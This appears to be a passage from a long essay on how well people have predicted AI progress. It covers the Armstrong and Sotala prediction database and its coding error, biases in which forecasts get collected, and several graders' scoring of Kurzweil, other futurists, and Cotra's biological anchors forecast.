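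As Grace read it, the "expert" label covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who gave reasons was therefore classed as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Brooks, Good, Moravec and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist whose *Life* article contained the quotation Minsky disowned, counted as an expert. Only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, but another thirty were doubtful for other reasons.

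Armstrong and Sotala compared predictions based on unexplained expert judgement with all the others, and found that the two sets looked alike. Grace was not surprised, because whether people mention their reasons on a given occasion probably has little to do with the date they expect.

Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that they had made a mistake. In a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) explained that he had coded the data one way and that they reached the false conclusion because they misunderstood each other about what it meant. He noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data. MIRI added a warning to its copy of the paper in October 2017, almost five years after publication.

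Sotala maintained that three other grounds still supported the broader conclusion that AI experts are not good at predicting when AI will arrive. Experts disagree widely with each other, many past predictions have proved false, and psychologists have found that expertise develops poorly in tasks like this one. The psychological argument does not depend on the database. People learn to judge well when they face similar cases repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, as a chess player does. Nobody has seen human-level AI arrive, so nobody has had that kind of feedback.

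The failed predictions give less reason to distrust recent forecasts than they seem to. Armstrong and Sotala had 15 predictions whose deadlines had passed, and because these looked much like the whole collection, they suspected that recent forecasts shared the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that the comparison is skewed. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty, and that no AI has appeared by the end of 2010. Six of the nine forecasts have then failed, including all three ten-year forecasts but only one of the three thirty-year forecasts. Failures always over-represent short forecasts until the long ones have had time to fail too. If the failures still resemble the whole set, recent forecasters must have given fewer long forecasts than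 earlier forecasters did.

### Which groups gave earlier dates

AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, predictions that the same person had repeated within ten years, and some entries that were not about general AI. It also added a few that the search had missed. Under Armstrong's coding, the median date remained 2030.

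It also coded the statements differently, recording the earliest year by which a person implied that human-level AI was more likely than not to exist. The median of these years was 2037. It sorted people into those working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of a human mind, those working on other parts of AI, futurists, and everyone else. After Grace's discovery, Armstrong used the same four groups to count again how far ahead people's predicted dates were, and the last two columns show his counts.

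| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date of those predictions | Share 10 to 25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The shares come from a larger set that includes older predictions. Armstrong thought that every group except the "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, though he called the data incredibly sparse.

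AGI researchers and futurists, the two groups most likely to hold a strong general view of where AI is heading, gave median dates about twenty years earlier than other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* ranks AGI researchers and other AI researchers by optimism within each group, then compares people of the same rank. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic and sixty or more between the most pessimistic. If the AGI researchers had made their predictions earlier, that would account for part of the difference, but nobody checked whether they had.

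The rest has two plausible explanations. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to go into AGI research, so the field attracts optimists whatever the evidence. AI Impacts guesses that this selection moves the group's median date about two decades earlier. But AGI researchers may also know something that others don't, and the collection cannot separate the two explanations because the predicted event has not happened. If it happens in the 2030s, as the prediction markets cited by Sarma and colleagues suggest, the AGI researchers' median will prove more accurate than their more cautious colleagues' median of 2051.

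For predictions made before 2000, the order was reversed. The median predicted date was 1988 for seven AI researchers and 2031 for eight futurists. Most of those AI researchers were writing in the field's first decades. All six of the collection's predictions from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of this would be 1 in 64.

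Apart from those six, the typical wait hardly changed over the decades. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait was 0.13, and predictions from before and after 2000 had similar distributions. Someone who thinks AI has a 3 percent chance of arriving in any given year should give a median wait of about 23 years, and should give the same answer a decade later if that chance has not changed. A steady wait therefore does not show that forecasters ignored what happened in the meantime.

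### Public statements and private answers

People who volunteer a prediction differ from people who answer a questionnaire. When AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements from similar groups, the median dates in the surveys were roughly a decade later on average, ranging from two years earlier to two decades later. The matching was rough, and one set of interviews was counted both as a survey and as public statements. The true gap may be larger, because public statements can give later dates than the speaker expects. A person who says "there will be AI by 2060" may expect it by 2040, but the collection records 2060.

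AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons for the gap. Someone who expects AI in ten years has a more urgent reason to write about it, and finds a publisher more easily, than someone who expects it in a hundred. People also tend to announce beliefs they think others lack. Suppose ten authors write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the others will have no reason to, so someone collecting predictions will record five early ones and no late ones.

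Collectors can also introduce this bias. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor over whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The original database recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's. AI Impacts tried to correct such cases and estimated that the remaining bias shifts median dates by less than a decade.

The views of sceptics who gave no date are harder to recover. When Wang and Potter made their list, they counted philosophers' arguments that machines can never think as predictions. Those arguments contain no year, so they could not be among the 95 dated predictions.

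### Who is in the collection

The search also drew heavily on a few groups of people. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in the revised collection, about 70 percent, came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Another 18 were by a close group of futurists who had met in the 1990s on mailing lists about transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to move beyond human biological limits. The other 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. That leaves 19 from everyone else, although Muehlhauser's page gives 29, which doesn't add up.

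The searchers had ties to two of these sources. They worked for MIRI, which created LessWrong, the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been active on a mailing list that the futurists used. Muehlhauser thinks that searchers from the machine learning community might have found quite different forecasts. There were many more predictions to find. AI Impacts had counted about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI by 2018, including survey answers, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*, a paper based on a survey of machine learning researchers.

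This makes it difficult to learn anything about worldview from the collection. The 18 futurists read and argued with one another for years, so their forecasts are closer to one opinion repeated than to 18 independent ones. If the forecasts prove wrong, it might be because strong believers in rapid progress forecast badly, or because this circle made a mistake other believers would not have made. The collection also has no comparable group of committed sceptics. Kruel's interviews are more useful because they are more like a small survey, with a varied group of people answering roughly the same questions at about the same time.

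### Lists of failures

Newer collections concentrate on predictions whose deadlines have passed. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) marks each entry as either "closed (falsified)" or "open". It has no status for predictions that come true, so the failure rate among its closed predictions is 100 percent, and would be even if forecasters were usually right.

Some of the archive's entries are unreliable. It includes the 1970 quotation that Minsky denied, without mentioning the denial. It also repeats the common mistake of dating Simon's 1960 forecast to 1965. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". The archive gave this prediction a deadline of 2021 and marked it falsified.

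Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) is more open about its method. It lists 44 statements by 30 people, all with deadlines before 28 August 2026, and warns that some of its verdicts are debatable. Nine people made 23 of the statements, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, made six. Because the list includes only failures, it cannot show whether Musk forecasts unusually badly or just unusually often. If one person makes a hundred forecasts and gets ninety right, and another makes five and gets them all wrong, a list of failures will include ten from the first and five from the second, making the better forecaster look worse.

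Keenable counts only two of its 44 misses as too pessimistic, Dreyfus on chess and a forecast by Brooks that the era of deep learning would end by 2020. At least one more belongs with them, that of the Scottish chess master David Levy. He won a 1968 bet that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, but he is on the list because he extended the bet and eventually lost. The list would still be lopsided, though its makers could hardly have avoided that. A prediction that something will not happen by 2020 is wrong only if it happens by then, and a prediction that it will never happen has no deadline.

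A collection that includes successes still has this problem if it is small and its forecasts were chosen for their boldness. On 4 September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts and scored one of the five as a hit, Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site's makers choose what they call the "loudest" predictions. Even in a random sample of five, one success would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate from below 1 percent to about 70 percent.

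The Ledger does publish a grading rule for every forecast, so readers can disagree with the rule. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The Ledger grades this forecast by whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023, so it scores the forecast as a miss. That is a fair verdict on Hinton's advice, but his prediction was about how well the software would read scans, which the number of working radiologists does not measure.

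### Predictions chosen before the outcome

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who writes on LessWrong as jessicata, publishes a yearly list of AI predictions and grades the older ones as they come due. When she sees a prediction, she sets an email reminder to check on its date whether it came true, as she explained in *2023 in AI predictions*. Because she chooses predictions before anyone knows the outcome, one that succeeds is as likely to appear on her list as one that fails.

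Her review of 2025 graded 11 predictions. She judged one correct, one partly correct and nine false, mostly false or likely false. Eight of the nine were overestimates. One, for example, was a score of 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, but the best score she found was 37.2 percent. The ninth was her own prediction that language models would probably not manage certain word puzzles that people find easy, and she later said she had underestimated their progress. The one correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, who had said that no system would complete more than four tasks on a list of difficult ones by the end of the year.

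Marking a prediction "false" leaves out how confident the forecaster was. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so his Brier score on that question is 0.36. Someone who had said 99 percent would also have been marked "false", but with a worse score of 0.98.

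Taylor could not have selected the predictions she logged in advance by how they turned out, but she still chose which opinions to log. She describes the list as a convenience sample and prefers specific claims about the near future, which mostly come from people who expect a lot to happen soon. A reader of the 2023 list complained that it left out the many people who expected human-level AI to take a long time. Taylor replied that this seemed to her the default view and so did not stand out, and she added two sceptics. Five of the 11 predictions in the 2025 review were made that year, and she does not say whether she chose them before or after their outcomes were clear. Her count is decent evidence that people who made striking claims about 2025 usually expected too much. It does not show how they compare with people who held more moderate views, because the list includes few of them.

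A forecaster can avoid this problem by letting someone else choose the questions. In December 2024 Ajeya Cotra, who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence, recorded her predictions for the end of 2025 in a survey run by the forecasting group Sage. She overestimated progress on benchmarks and underestimated AI companies' revenue. Collectors of bold public claims would probably have left out the revenue forecast.

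## Grading Ray Kurzweil and other futurists statement by statement

A collector of predictions can also avoid cherry-picking the misses by grading every forecast one person made in one place. Among committed futurists, Ray Kurzweil is the best subject for this. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in long series of short statements, most of which follow from one theory of technological change. Several graders have scored his forecasts line by line, and their results range from 7 to 94 percent correct.

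### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil became known for inventing a machine that reads printed text aloud to blind people. Around 1980 he began collecting data on technology because he thought most inventions fail through bad timing. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, calls the pattern he found the "law of accelerating returns". Under this law, the basic measures of any information technology, such as the computing power a dollar buys, grow exponentially, even through wars and recessions. He traces the curve for computing back to the 1890 US census, the first to use counting machines.

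Any one kind of hardware improves quickly for a while and then levels off. In the 1950s engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller or cheaper, which gave them a reason to turn to transistors, and computing as a whole kept improving. Kurzweil counts Moore's law, the rule that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, as only the fifth such stage. He also thinks the doubling speeds up, because engineers use each generation of machines to design the next. His law of accelerating returns can't predict which company will win, and it doesn't cover products like razors, which are not information technologies. He thinks medicine became an information technology once biologists could treat genes as software.

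Kurzweil uses the law to date a prediction by estimating how much computing a task needs and finding the year when that much will be cheap. In 1999 he expected a $1,000 computer to do a trillion calculations a second by 2009, and a $4,000 computer to match the human brain, at 20 quadrillion calculations a second, by 2019. He expected that by 2029 researchers would have worked out how the brain functions and built a machine that could pass for a person. *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026), a Popular Mechanics article reprinted by a Croatian newspaper, links the 2029 date to a trillion calculations a second, but Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2009.

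Any error in the curve then affects every forecast based on it. Suppose computing power doubles every T years. A task that needs K times today's computing power becomes feasible after T × log₂K years. If the true doubling time is T′, the wait is T′ ÷ T times as long as forecast, however large K is. Someone who expects computing power to double every year, when it actually doubles every eighteen months, will be five years early on a ten-year forecast and ten years early on a twenty-year one. That person expects a millionfold gain after twenty years, but the actual gain is about ten-thousandfold. Forecasts from a single curve tend to fail together, so a grader learns much less from marking a hundred of them than from marking a hundred unrelated ones.

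Kurzweil's method worked for chess, a problem that raw computing power could largely solve. In a 1990 book, he forecast that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998. Deep Blue did so in 1997, giving him a timing ratio of 0.9, compared with Simon's 3.9. The method did not work for life expectancy. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that it was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year. The software engineer Dan Luu, who graded Kurzweil and several other futurists in 2022, points out that the true figure at the time was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his date for passing one year per year from 2011 to 2029.

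### Kurzweil's marks and other people's

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 that looked wrong. Kurzweil answered that he had made 108 and that singling out seven was unfair. By his count, 89 were entirely correct and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 94 percent. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, described the exchange later that year in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*.

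By October, Kurzweil was counting 147 forecasts for 2009 in the same book. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 percent that his admirers still quote. That figure covers one book's forecasts for one year, which he graded himself, but Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, presented it as the success rate of all Kurzweil's predictions since the 1990s.

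Kurzweil had a point about the seven, but he graded himself leniently. He counted "three-dimensional chips are commonly used" as true because most image sensors and some other specialised chips had stacked layers. The same essay quotes analysts who expected the newest type of 3-D chip to reach only 6 percent of the semiconductor market by 2015. Other futurists have been just as lenient with themselves. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, a futurist reviewed forecasts he had made in the 1990s about 2025 and judged 66 percent correct and 22 percent essentially correct. Luu came across another who had given himself five out of ten, while most people discussing the result online gave him zero or one.

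For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong split the 2009 chapter into 172 statements and recruited outside volunteers to grade them. Each volunteer got the list in a different random order, so that nobody could pick the easy ones. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, each grading between 10 and all 172 statements, for a total of 531 grades. Even with two years' grace, 42 percent of the grades were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. The rest were undecided. One volunteer supplied almost a third of the grades, but averaging by volunteer hardly changed the result.

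A second group, recruited on the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, rating 30 percent true and 57 percent false. Its members could choose which statements to mark, and their instructions left out the rule about ignoring neighbouring statements, so some may have marked a true statement down because the one beside it was false. Armstrong concluded in *Assessing Kurzweil* that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment", since even 30 percent was much better than chance. Chance is hard to calculate here because nobody can list everything that might have been written in 1999 about 2009, and when a reader asked Armstrong how he had done it, he offered only a subjective impression.

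In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom marked every statement. Of their 3,078 marks, about 12 percent each were "true" and "weakly true", 15 percent were "weakly false" and half were "false". The volunteers were unanimous on five statements, all about virtual reality, and marked all five false. One was that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available by 2019. The statement they rated most accurate was that there would still be a human underclass, which Armstrong thought a better prediction than it sounds, given how utopian many expectations were in 1999.

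The 2019 forecasts may have done worse because they looked further ahead, but the grading rules also changed. Armstrong gave the 2009 forecasts until 2011 to come true, but asked the assessors of the 2019 forecasts to judge 2019 itself. Some readers suggested that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had more or less come true by 2019. That would fit a forecaster who is always ten years early, or one who expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. The 2019 forecasts should come true around 2029 under the first explanation and around 2039 under the second. One reader gave the first a 15 percent chance and the second 25 percent, which leaves most of the probability on neither.

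Luu graded a different text, the bulleted list of Kurzweil's forecasts on Wikipedia that Diamandis had cited for his 86 percent figure. The dates in the list range from 1985 to 2019. Luu took each item as written and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7 percent. Adding a few borderline items made it 7 of 62.

Luu also objected, correctly, that Armstrong's 12 percent is a share of marks, not of statements. Averaging the marks for each statement first leaves only 3 of the 105 as "true". But it also leaves only 32 as "false", because a single dissenter pulls an average away from either end of the scale. Luu's other complaint, that volunteers skipped statements as they liked, matters less, because Armstrong got the same percentages after leaving out the four people with gaps in their answers.

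| Grader | Forecasts for | Statements | Right, at least mostly | Wrong, at least mostly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | about 65% |
| Luu | 1985 to 2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

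Nearly all the misses overestimate the pace of progress, but the format makes that likely. A prediction that a device will be in use by 2009 is correct if the device arrived in 2003, so it can be wrong only if the device is late. The list also leaves out important developments that Kurzweil failed to foresee.

### How one statement can score both ways

One of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, in Wikipedia's version, was that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use". By then neural networks were in wide use, but genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, were not. Luu marked the statement wrong because it required both. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* counted it in Kurzweil's favour, since most people in 1999 would have dismissed the idea. Graded as two claims, it is half right. In the book itself, Kurzweil made the stronger claim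 that most of the world's computing would be devoted to the two techniques, which is hard to defend for 2019.

Kurzweil also wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, for a score of 50 percent. Graded as a single forecast, the prediction would score zero. The second half was easy to predict, but Armstrong had told his markers not to penalise triviality, and had given "computers will get faster" as an example of a true prediction. One reader thought the second half should not have been a separate item, because saying that intelligent roads serve long-distance traffic already implies that local roads are ordinary.

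Splitting the text into more statements can also count against Kurzweil. Three of the five unanimous misses for 2019 were that the artificial sense of touch would be widely available, that doctors and couples would use it, and that people would often prefer it to meeting in person. If the first is false, the other two must be too. A grader who treated all three as one prediction would have counted one miss.

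Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 people who spoke different languages would commonly talk by phone through translation software. He accepts that nobody was selling such a product in June 2009, but says that by December translation apps were among the most popular on smartphones. He conceded to Anissimov that one could quibble over "common". A strict marker would call the forecast false, but one who allows two extra years might accept it. In 2020 a reader of Armstrong's results thought that ordinary conversation through such apps had become realistic only in the previous few years. If so, the wait was nearly twenty years instead of the ten he forecast, a timing ratio of almost 2.

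Even a clearly correct prediction may be less impressive than it looks. Admirers often mention that Kurzweil's 1990 book predicted portable computers with wireless links to libraries and databases around the world. Rennie replied that anyone in France could have seen this coming. France had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals since 1981, and by 1987 people there were using almost three million of them to look up numbers and chat with strangers. Luu similarly complained that most of the forecasts he marked correct were safe, such as that the world economy would not collapse, and owed little to accelerating returns.

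Armstrong's volunteers also varied in strictness. Before recruiting them, he had marked ten statements himself and found five true to some extent. A reader who reviewed his marking put the share at 10 to 20 percent, because the reader required every part of a statement to be basically right, while Armstrong required only most of it to be. The stricter rule lowered the score by a factor of at least two and a half.

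### Other futurists and Luu's explanation

Luu wanted to know which habits of thought go with accurate forecasts. He took his futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones to avoid choosing people by their results. Michio Kaku, a physicist and broadcaster who had interviewed more than 150 scientists for his 1997 book *Visions*, got 3 percent of his predictions right in the part that Luu graded. Patrick Dixon, a writer on business trends, got 10 percent right in a book from 1998. Buckminster Fuller and Gerard O'Neill got nothing right, but they were graded on very few forecasts. Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's forecasts were too vague to score.

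Since everybody on the list had done badly, Luu added some people he remembered as good forecasters. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9, or 50 percent, for his 2004 predictions about the software industry. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets. Luu also admired internal memos by Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives in the 1990s, though they contained no dated predictions he could grade.

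Luu thinks the futurists failed because each confidently applied one or two "big ideas" to every subject, knew those subjects only superficially, and never examined past mistakes. Kaku, for instance, expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020 but fibre optics to survive, because he considered only fibre optics a quantum technology. Dixon saw correctly that telephone lines were getting cheaper, and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. Kurzweil extrapolated the growth in computing power without looking at what drove it, although undergraduates at the time were learning that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Luu, who avoided reading other people's evaluations until his own was nearly finished, reached conclusions similar to those of Philip Tetlock's earlier research on political experts.

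Luu's comparison is a weak test of that explanation. He acknowledges that he may have remembered Yegge and Caplan because they had been right. Caplan mostly takes the safe side against other people's rash claims, and he won at least one bet narrowly: he bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on January 31, 2020. Yegge was writing about his own trade, mostly five to ten years ahead, and his 50 percent score on nine predictions is compatible with a true rate from about a quarter to three quarters. Luu graded all the forecasts himself, knowing who had made them.

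The groups also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of holding a big idea. The futurists also made predictions about subjects they did not know, looked further ahead and earned their living from bold claims. Every futurist on the list had a big idea, so the comparison can't show how one without a big idea would have scored. Luu also looked briefly at famous pessimists and found them no better. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened a 1968 book by announcing that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, and later changed the text to "the 1970s and 1980s". So a strong view can lead people to predict too much disaster as well as too much progress.

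### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, judged futurists more favorably in the same year. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that people are very bad at predicting so far ahead. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) tested this claim on the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

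He commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, which gathered about a third of the three men's non-fiction, searched it for predictions and marked those with a horizon of at least thirty years. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb used the author's average horizon. It also rated difficulty from 1 (already common knowledge) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). The "hard" column below covers ratings of 4 and 5.

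| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, without the third group | Share right, with the third group as wrong | Share right among hard predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most, having predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents and books on a telephone screen, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. Karnofsky thought Clarke's predictions were solid but less surprising, and Heinlein's close to useless. Many of Heinlein's errors were about space travel, the subject he cared about most. Clarke made the same kind of mistake when he expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983.

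Luu disagreed with both the grading and Karnofsky's interpretation of the results. Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, which Luu counts as misses. Luu also argued that some of the "right" predictions were hardly predictions, such as a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Arb paid for corrections, and readers of Karnofsky's post soon found some. Heinlein had predicted that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft across the continent, and Arb had marked this correct because of autopilots. After a reader complained, the data collector changed the grade to "ambiguous", but the reader still thought the prediction was clearly wrong.

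The choice of writers may not be as neutral as Karnofsky hoped, since novels that got the future badly wrong are less likely to become classics. He also had a reason to want a good result, and Luu thought this showed in how he rounded. Karnofsky conceded that no benchmark separates a "fine" record from a bad one. He concluded only that even if today's forecasts of transformative AI are no better than Asimov's guesses, a roughly 50% chance of being right is enough to take them seriously. That holds only if transformative AI is about as hard to forecast as the average item in Arb's list, which a few readers doubted.

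He rated Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive but with some notable hits. He also recalled an evaluation of *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which found about 45 percent of its forecasts accurate. Karnofsky takes such rates as evidence of some foresight. Muehlhauser calls Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident, because he reads them as 90 to 95 percent sure. Both can be right, because forecasters can have some foresight and still be too confident. If Kahn and Wiener had put 90 percent on every forecast, their Brier score would be 0.45, where lower is better. Putting 45 percent on each of the same forecasts would have scored 0.25. Kurzweil sounded at least as sure in 1999 as they had, and he was right less often.

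### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor that it would, with $20,000 at stake for the winner's chosen charity. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the full rules, which are much stricter than Turing's. A committee of three, one from each side and one neutral, appoints three judges and three human contestants whom the judges don't know. Each judge spends two hours exchanging typed messages with each of the three people and the computer, without being told which is which. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four from least to most human, and the computer has to rank at least as high as two of the three people.

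The judges GPT-4.5 fooled in 2025 had only five minutes, while judges in Kurzweil's bet have two hours with each contestant. Kurzweil has also been strict about what counts as passing. He did not claim victory when the chatbot Eugene Goostman made headlines in 2014, and according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims that machines had passed. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds that people still disagree about whether language models have passed and whether passing would mean that they think.

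Forecasters lean towards Kurzweil in his bet with Mitchell Kapor. Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, stood at 85 percent in October 2025, with 525 participants. A few months earlier, he stood at 60 percent on a prediction market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* Kapor can still win if judges given two hours find a habit that reveals the machine.

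If Kurzweil wins, it will be partly for reasons he did not foresee. He expected researchers to succeed by figuring out how the brain works, whereas language models learn from enormous amounts of text. He said on episode 851 of TWiT's *Intelligent Machines* that such models could not have existed without the exponential growth of computing, which is true and is the best evidence for his law. Luu gave futurists credit for forecasts that came true by a different route than predicted, though he noted that a strict reading would not. Someone who wanted to know in 1999 when machines would hold a convincing conversation would have cared more about the date than the mechanism.

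Kurzweil also expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029, and itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reports that he still held this view in September 2026. That month Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither defined the term. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a program must work out the aim of unfamiliar games without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard set-up and 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning from one step to the next.

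If Huang is right, Kurzweil's thirty-year forecast of human-level AI came true after 27 years, a timing ratio of 0.9. If human-level AI arrives in the 2030s, the ratio will be between 1.0 and 1.3. If it arrives in 2047, the researchers' median forecast, the ratio will be 1.6. All of these ratios are better than the founders', and probably better than Kurzweil's own for the translating telephone, so the prediction people found hardest to believe may turn out to be his most accurate.

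Kurzweil dates the "singularity", when people merge with their machines and become vastly more intelligent, to 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds gaps in how he derived the date. He picks the point when new hardware is a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today, but doesn't explain why the much earlier arrival of human-level machines would not already transform the world. The economist John Quiggin, who reviewed the argument in 2005 and returned to it in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away. That is unfair to Kurzweil, at least, whose date was 40 years away in 2005 and is 19 years away in 2026.

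## Forecasters who expect transformative AI soon

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast human-level AI using a more careful version of Kurzweil's method, and her date now looks about twenty years too late. Other forecasters who expect transformative AI soon have written detailed scenarios, some of them month by month, so graders could start checking them within a year. These forecasters have overestimated progress in some cases and underestimated it in others.

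### The biological anchors forecast

Cotra compared the computation needed to train a human-level AI with the computation developers could afford each year, measuring both in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, so Cotra derived several estimates from biology, which she called anchors, and averaged them, weighting each by how plausible she found it. One started from the size of the human brain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, training a network that large would take about 10³⁰ FLOP multiplied by a "horizon", a measure of how long the AI has to wait to learn whether it acted well. That might be one second for a slot machine and ten years for starting a company. Another anchor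 added up the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution. The median date was 2053, though by 2022 Cotra had moved her own to 2040.

In 2026, Alexander revisited the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He relied on John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared actual growth rates since 2020 with those assumed by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who had updated her model.

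| Growth per year | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Both together | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

As a rough calculation, suppose that human-level AI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as developers had in 2020, about the distance Alexander has in mind. At 3.6-fold growth a year, getting there takes 12 ÷ log₁₀3.6, or about 22 years, which means around 2042. At 10.7-fold, it takes just under 12 years. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 13 years, so that figure accounts for most of the error. When Crox put all the actual rates into Davidson's version, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

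Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, halved every 16 months, a gain of 68 percent a year. Cotra lowered this to about 30 percent because researchers can work directly on a narrow test like this one but not on transformative AI. Later research found that apparent progress differs tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

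One reader at Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast in advance, and that if she had got this number right, she would have adjusted another to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that she had only one usable study to work from. The reader answered that she had other choices in 2020, because her 2022 revision made about five changes that brought the date forward and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, but conceded that the revision came before ChatGPT changed the public mood. The reader's explanation is hard to test, but people can hold back a forecast to seem reasonable.

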